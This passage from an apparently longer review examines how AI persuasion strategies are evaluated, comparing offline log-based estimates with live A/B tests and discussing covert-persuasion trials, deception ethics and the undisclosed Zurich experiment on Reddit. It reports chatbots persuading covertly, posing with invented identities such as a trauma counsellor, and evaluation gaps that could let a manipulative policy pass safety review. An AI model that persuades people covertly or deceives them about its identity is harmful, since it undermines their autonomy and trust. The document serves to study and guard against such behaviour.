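Changing the agents lowered accuracy only slightly. Shapira and colleagues' network was 81.8% accurate when trained on 34 people who had faced the same agents as the person it was predicting, and 80.2% accurate when trained on 34 people who had faced the other set of agents. But both sets consisted of simple rules for choosing among the same seven reviews, so the gap could be much larger for a policy that writes its own messages. The data also exclude people who gave up before beating all six agents, and they may have been easier to mislead.

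Shapira and colleagues call their task off-policy evaluation, but they predict individual choices and do not estimate how well a new agent would do. Accuracy on individual choices does not determine how accurate such an estimate would be. A model with 83.6% accuracy could misjudge how often people accept by 16 points if all its errors were in the same direction, or get the rate exactly right if they cancelled out. The study is therefore good evidence that old interactions can help build a user model for the direct method, but weaker evidence that the method can measure a new strategy's influence.

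### How offline estimates compare with A/B tests

Companies that run recommender systems can check offline estimates against the results of live tests. Gilotte and colleagues did so with 39 A/B tests at Criteo that covered hundreds of billions of recommendations. They compared four estimators, all with weights capped at 100.

| Estimator | Correlation with A/B results | Real improvements missed |
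|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 | 64% |
| Capped and normalised | 0.24 | 33% |
| Normalised within groups of similar displays | 0.36 | 28% |
| Normalised for each display | 0.49 | 16% |

Gilotte and colleagues give an example that shows why the finer methods do better. Under the old policy, registered customers make up a tenth of users and are worth 10 each, while the rest are worth 1, for an average of 1.9. A new policy shows registered customers more good deals and raises their value to 12, so the true average rises to 2.1. But the two policies differ most for these customers, so capping removes 30% of their weight. The normalised estimate for the new policy is then 1.8, which wrongly suggests that it is worse than the old one.

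A policy that manipulates a few susceptible people would create the same problem. It would differ most from the old system in conversations with those people, and capping would give less weight to the records of those conversations.

*Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) ranked 12 recommenders at Spotify from logs and compared the rankings with A/B tests. The measure was how often a playlist shown to a user led to at least 30 seconds of listening. Random guessing would correctly order about 33 of the 66 pairs of recommenders.

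| Offline method | Pairs in the right order | Offline winner's place in A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 100 | 44 | 9th |
| Weights capped at 1,000,000 | 47 | 9th |
| Uncapped weights, randomly ordered playlists only | 46 | 6th |
| Weights capped at 100,000 and normalised | 54 | 2nd |

The best method ranked the two best systems first and second, but in reverse order. It also greatly overestimated their advantage. It estimated that its top-ranked system beat the baseline by 168%, but the actual gain was 49%. The researchers identified the best settings by comparing them with the A/B results, so we would need new A/B tests to know whether the same settings work again. Randomly ordered playlists should have provided the cleanest data, but Spotify had only 6,285 such sessions because random playlists annoy users.

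The most misleading result, which also looked the most certain, came with a cap of 100. The cap made the estimates precise but not accurate, so the method found significant differences between most pairs of systems but picked the ninth-best as the winner.

Weaver and colleagues compared offline estimates with two 14-day live tests at Amazon Music. In one test, the service chose a newly released song a fixed share of the time when one was available. The estimates were relative to a policy that did not favour new songs.

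| Share of choices | New-release plays, predicted | New-release plays, actual | Listening time, predicted | Listening time, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +30% | +4% | −0.05% | −0.05% |
| 5% | +148% | +18% | −0.36% | −0.20% |
| 25% | +732% | +62% | −1.63% | −0.71% |

Estimates from the logs had the right direction for every change and ranked the policies correctly, but new-release plays rose only about a tenth as much as predicted. Part of the gap arises because the offline figures are averages per song and the live figures are totals per customer. In the other test, four new policies were supposed to produce about as many new-release plays as the existing one. The predicted change was small for three of them, and two of those three predictions had the wrong sign. Offline estimates seem much more reliable for detecting large changes than for distinguishing similar policies.

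How well logs predict live results also depends on the outcome measured. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) followed a test with over 40 million users of a short-video platform for a week. For a new ranking policy, the daily offline estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with live results when the outcome was an explicit signal, such as a like, but only 0.17 when it was an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end. Clicking on a video in the feed studied took users to another feed, so whether they finished one video depended on what else they saw, which violates an assumption of the estimator. Both correlations are rough because they are based on only a few days of data.

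### From clicks to conversations and beliefs

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to conversations. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) compared policies for when a working health coach should use its tools, based on its logs. Heavy tool use gave the best average result but harmed users who had little health knowledge and high confidence in their abilities. The researchers had to reconstruct how likely the old system was to choose each action, which could have biased the estimates. Still, the study is a good example of how logs can show effects that an average hides, since a small trial would probably have missed the harm to this group.

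In *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025) used recorded conversations about donating to charity to generate alternative versions of what might have happened, then trained a persuasion policy on them. The policy's total rewards were higher than the baselines', but those rewards depend partly on the generated conversations, so they don't show that the policy would raise more money from people.

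Even a perfect estimate covers only outcomes the log records, usually clicks, purchases or return visits. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a model on mental-health conversations to predict how many more messages a user will send and whether they will return within a given number of days. A user may return because the chatbot helped or because they have become dependent on it, and the log records the same return visit in both cases.

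Linking surveys to the log can help. In *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023), a chatbot encouraged 671 daily smokers to do preparatory exercises over up to five sessions. The chatbot could cite experts, appeal to commitment or to what other people do, help the smoker make a plan, or use no persuasion. In each session, it asked whether people wanted to do the new exercise and felt they needed to, and how much effort they had put into the last one. The 2,366 records of consecutive sessions therefore link each tactic to the person's later motivation as well as their reported behaviour.

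With such data, researchers can replace r in the estimators with the change in a survey answer, but the surveys have to ask about something stable. Albers and colleagues' chatbot proposed a different exercise each time, so a change in motivation may partly reflect the exercise. A log also lacks answers from people who didn't respond, so a tactic that drives annoyed users away before the next survey will look better than it is.

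### Screening candidates and shrinking trials

Logs are most useful for choosing what to test. Gruson and colleagues describe a process in which engineers can evaluate 200 ideas a week offline but only five in A/B tests. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, also describes using offline tests to make a shortlist, but warns that they often agree poorly with live results. The evidence from Criteo and Spotify supports using logs this way when interactions are short, action probabilities were recorded and the tactics are familiar, provided that the estimator has worked on earlier A/B tests at the same company.

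Logs are much less suitable for showing that a strategy is harmless. Capped estimates tend to understate the effect of actions that the new policy takes more often than the logged one did, so a safety team that relied on them could approve a policy that manipulates people.

Logs cannot replace a new trial when the tactic is new, when the strategy depends on a long sequence of moves, or when the question is about beliefs that nobody measured. A company could add a new tactic to 1% of its ordinary conversations and evaluate it from the logs later, but this would be an experiment on people and would need the same ethical safeguards. It would also take 100,000 conversations to obtain 1,000 that use the tactic.

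Off-policy methods can still make a trial smaller. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, ran 10,000 computer-generated comparisons of two similar policies. A simple A/B test picked the worse policy 27.5% of the time, while the inverse-propensity estimator did so 9.1% of the time using only logs from one policy. In an A/B test, one group can happen to get more of the keen users. The estimator evaluated both policies on the same records, so an unusually keen set of users raised both estimates and left the difference almost unchanged.

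That result comes from an artificial setting where the estimator's conditions held, so it doesn't show that logs beat A/B tests in practice. But Konishi and colleagues applied the same idea to A/B tests they built from real video-recommendation data, and reached the usual error rate with half as many records. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) describes a related method whose savings depend on how often the two policies would act alike. With no useful overlap, it gives the same answer as an ordinary A/B test, so a chatbot that has learned an entirely new way to persuade people would need a trial of the usual size.

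## Which strategies are hardest to test on people?

Strategies are hardest to test on people when they take months to work, fail once people know about them, or could seriously hurt someone. Researchers can test a slow strategy by paying for a longer trial. With a secret or dangerous one, they usually have to change the strategy, the participants or the outcome, so the trial no longer tests exactly what the simulation did.

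### Strategies that take months

A simulator can run months of conversation in hours, and training may repeat those months many times. If a policy needed 50 rounds of training on eight-week histories, the same training with people would take nearly eight years. A replay test needs only one round, but that round still takes as long as the strategy takes to carry out.

Velez and colleagues ran a trial on this scale with their assistant that argued covertly about universal basic income. The 3,160 participants spent four weeks getting to know the assistant before the covert arguments began, and these ran for eight weeks. The assistant was allowed to add one or two sentences about basic income at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation with a different chatbot at the end.

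To make the results easier to understand, the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

Part of the gap between the covert and open effects arose because the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Adjusting for people who never encountered the argument doubles the covert effect to 0.068 standard deviations, but that is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views did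 not change any more.

The rarity of suitable conversations is a good reason to distrust simulations in which every conversation is about the target topic, because they leave out the difficulty of raising it. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect, which counts against the idea that occasional nudges add up. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks why the persuasiveness measured in studies has not shown up in the wider world. The rarity of suitable conversations is plausibly part of the answer.

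The experiment provides much less evidence about slow strategies that a policy might learn. Velez and colleagues had optimised their instructions for how often and how naturally the assistant raised basic income, not for how far it moved people. They also didn't try the most obvious patient strategy, in which an assistant argues openly only after people have used it for weeks. Dezfouli and colleagues' trustee profited from a similarly patient strategy. A policy that tried to make users dependent on it would have an opportunity in every conversation, whatever the topic.

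Users may also leave before a slow strategy takes effect. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but Velez and colleagues were paying them for at least ten conversations a week. Training a policy on the simulated customers that Chen studied would hide this risk, because those customers rarely lost patience.

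### Strategies that work only in secret

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Warning people about a deception may stop it from working, but doesn't change the reasons an argument gives.

A trial with full disclosure could badly underestimate a covert strategy, because people may be harder to influence when they know that a message is meant to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them, and how, roughly halved its influence. Disclosing only that a message comes from AI may make little difference. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did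 not change how persuasive the messages were. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages*, people were even more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI.

In the United States, the committees that review research on people can approve studies that conceal their purpose. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists the conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without the concealment. Whenever possible, researchers must also debrief participants by explaining afterwards what really happened. The University of Pittsburgh allows an exception if debriefing would cause an unreasonable risk of harm.

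Researchers can also ask people to agree to deception in advance without saying what it will be. Under Texas A&M University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure Guidance* (2024), a deceptive study can qualify for an exemption only if participants agree in this way and the intervention is benign. *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* sets a similar rule for Prolific, a website where many of these studies find volunteers. Researchers may recruit only people who have said they are comfortable with deception, and those people can't see that a particular study uses this filter. But people who don't mind being deceived may respond differently from those who do.

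Velez and colleagues told participants only part of what the study involved. Their consent form mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information, but the assistant did not reveal its instructions. They acknowledge that the notice may have put people on their guard. In the 2026 study *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, researchers told participants that they would talk to an AI, hid its conversational strategies, and then revealed them in stages during an interview. This let the researchers record what people had believed before they learned the truth. Participants could withdraw their data.

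These rules cover deception in general. As of December 2026, there appears to be no widely adopted code for experiments on AI persuasion. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, found that fewer than a quarter of papers with new human data at two large AI conferences reported using safeguards such as independent ethical review.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of Reddit's debate forum ChangeMyView who had not agreed to take part. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI-written comments, posted from 33 accounts. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another language model acted as a simulated judge in a tournament between them, and the researchers posted the winner.

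For some replies, a program first inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The program's prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The accounts also used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to an identity in 43% of the comments.

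The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

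A university ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities. It told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible for the study.

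In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out four conditions for research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, the knowledge should be worth it, and participants should learn the truth as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably pushed the Reddit study's risk above that of daily life, though she admits she might not have foreseen it. A committee could guard against such surprises by asking for sample output and a list of claims the system may not make.

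The strongest argument for the researchers is that paid survey participants don't behave like people arguing on a forum, as the results of Velez and colleagues suggest. But that doesn't explain why the researchers didn't consult the moderators, who regularly help with research and could have kept the secret from users. The secrecy also greatly reduced the study's scientific value. Horizons reports that the AI changed minds three to six times as often as people did, but the team withdrew its findings, and the released comments don't show which model or method produced each one.

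Lack of consent alone does not make a field experiment this controversial. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) also lacked consent. It used automated accounts, some posing as human, to give awards to Reddit users, and the researchers planned to explain the experiment in a public post. That may be enough when the deception concerns an award, but a post that many participants will never see can't reliably correct a false belief.

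### Vulnerable people and dangerous outcomes

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares research that exposes people to misinformation or bots with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. Those trials favour healthy young adults. Sen and colleagues suggest that misinformation researchers could likewise screen out people with known risk factors, such as insecure work.

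Screening protects people, but it can exclude those a harmful policy would target. Williams and Carroll's chatbots, for example, targeted such people. Without them, even a trial large enough to detect rare susceptibility could find the policy harmless. Researchers could instead recruit people across the safe part of the range, for example from not lonely to mildly lonely, and test whether the effect grows with loneliness. If it does, the policy may harm lonelier people outside the trial, but the trend would not show how large the effect on them would be.

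Researchers also replace dangerous outcomes with safer ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, measured real donations to Save the Children and found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave chatbots hidden incentives but set the conversations in fictional everyday scenarios. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew that the personalised phishing messages were simulated, and none reached a real inbox.

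The case for such substitutes is that a tactic can work in the same way whatever the request. If an appeal to guilt raises donations to a children's charity, a fraudster could probably use it too. Substitutes also allow random assignment, whereas no ethical study could randomly assign people to a chatbot that tries to persuade them to hand over their savings.

People may behave differently when they have something to lose. Someone asked for their savings may check the story, wait a day or call a relative, which isn't worth doing when only a pound is at stake in a trial. But real danger can also make people easier to influence, because fear or loneliness may keep them from thinking clearly. A participant who plays a resident in a wildfire and agrees to evacuate has no home to leave and no reason to panic. A safe trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect in a dangerous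 situation, so its result is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

A strategy's effect can differ between outcomes even within one experiment. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots that promoted the theories substantially raised belief in them but had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. A trial that measured only the posts would have missed most of the influence.

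Varying the stakes within safe limits can provide some evidence about larger stakes. Suppose a tactic raises the share of people who give up a £1 bonus by 12 percentage points, a £5 bonus by 9 and a £20 bonus by 5. People seem to resist more as the amount rises, so the tactic is less likely to work with large sums. If the effect stayed at 12 points, there would be more reason to worry. Either way, the pattern may not hold for someone's savings, which could be far more than £20.

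### How researchers limit the harm

The simplest safeguards limit what a participant can lose. Researchers can supply the money at stake, cap it and return any losses. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken persuasion about feminism, limited the length of conversations and offered participants sources of support. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants the AI's instructions and warned them that such systems can give inaccurate information.

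A longer trial also needs monitoring and a stopping rule set in advance. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them immediately to sensitive or unsafe conversations. Suppose a team will pause its trial if two of the first 100 participants report serious distress. If the true rate of serious distress is 0.1%, the chance of a needless pause is about 0.5%. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of a pause is about 81%. Waiting for a statistically significant difference between groups would usually expose more people.

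Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief caused by their chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information also made it much less able to promote conspiracies, but a trial with that restriction would no longer test the original strategy. Even asking survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3% in an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, described by Sen and colleagues. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions offered an alternative explanation.

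Follow-up surveys show whether an influence outlasts the study. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested an instruction to argue that social media are good for mental health. Compared with a balanced instruction, it moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 about nine weeks after it ended. They planned a second survey four weeks after the main experiment but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so it is unclear how long the 21-point shift from the open conversation lasted.

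Finally, researchers have to decide how much to publish. Velez and colleagues printed their covert instructions in full, which seems reasonable because the instructions had little effect and anyone could write similar ones. Publishing a trained policy that reliably influences people is riskier, because others could use it immediately. Its developers could publish the design and results but share the policy only with vetted researchers. Fewer teams could then check the findings, so ideally an outside team would replicate them before publication.
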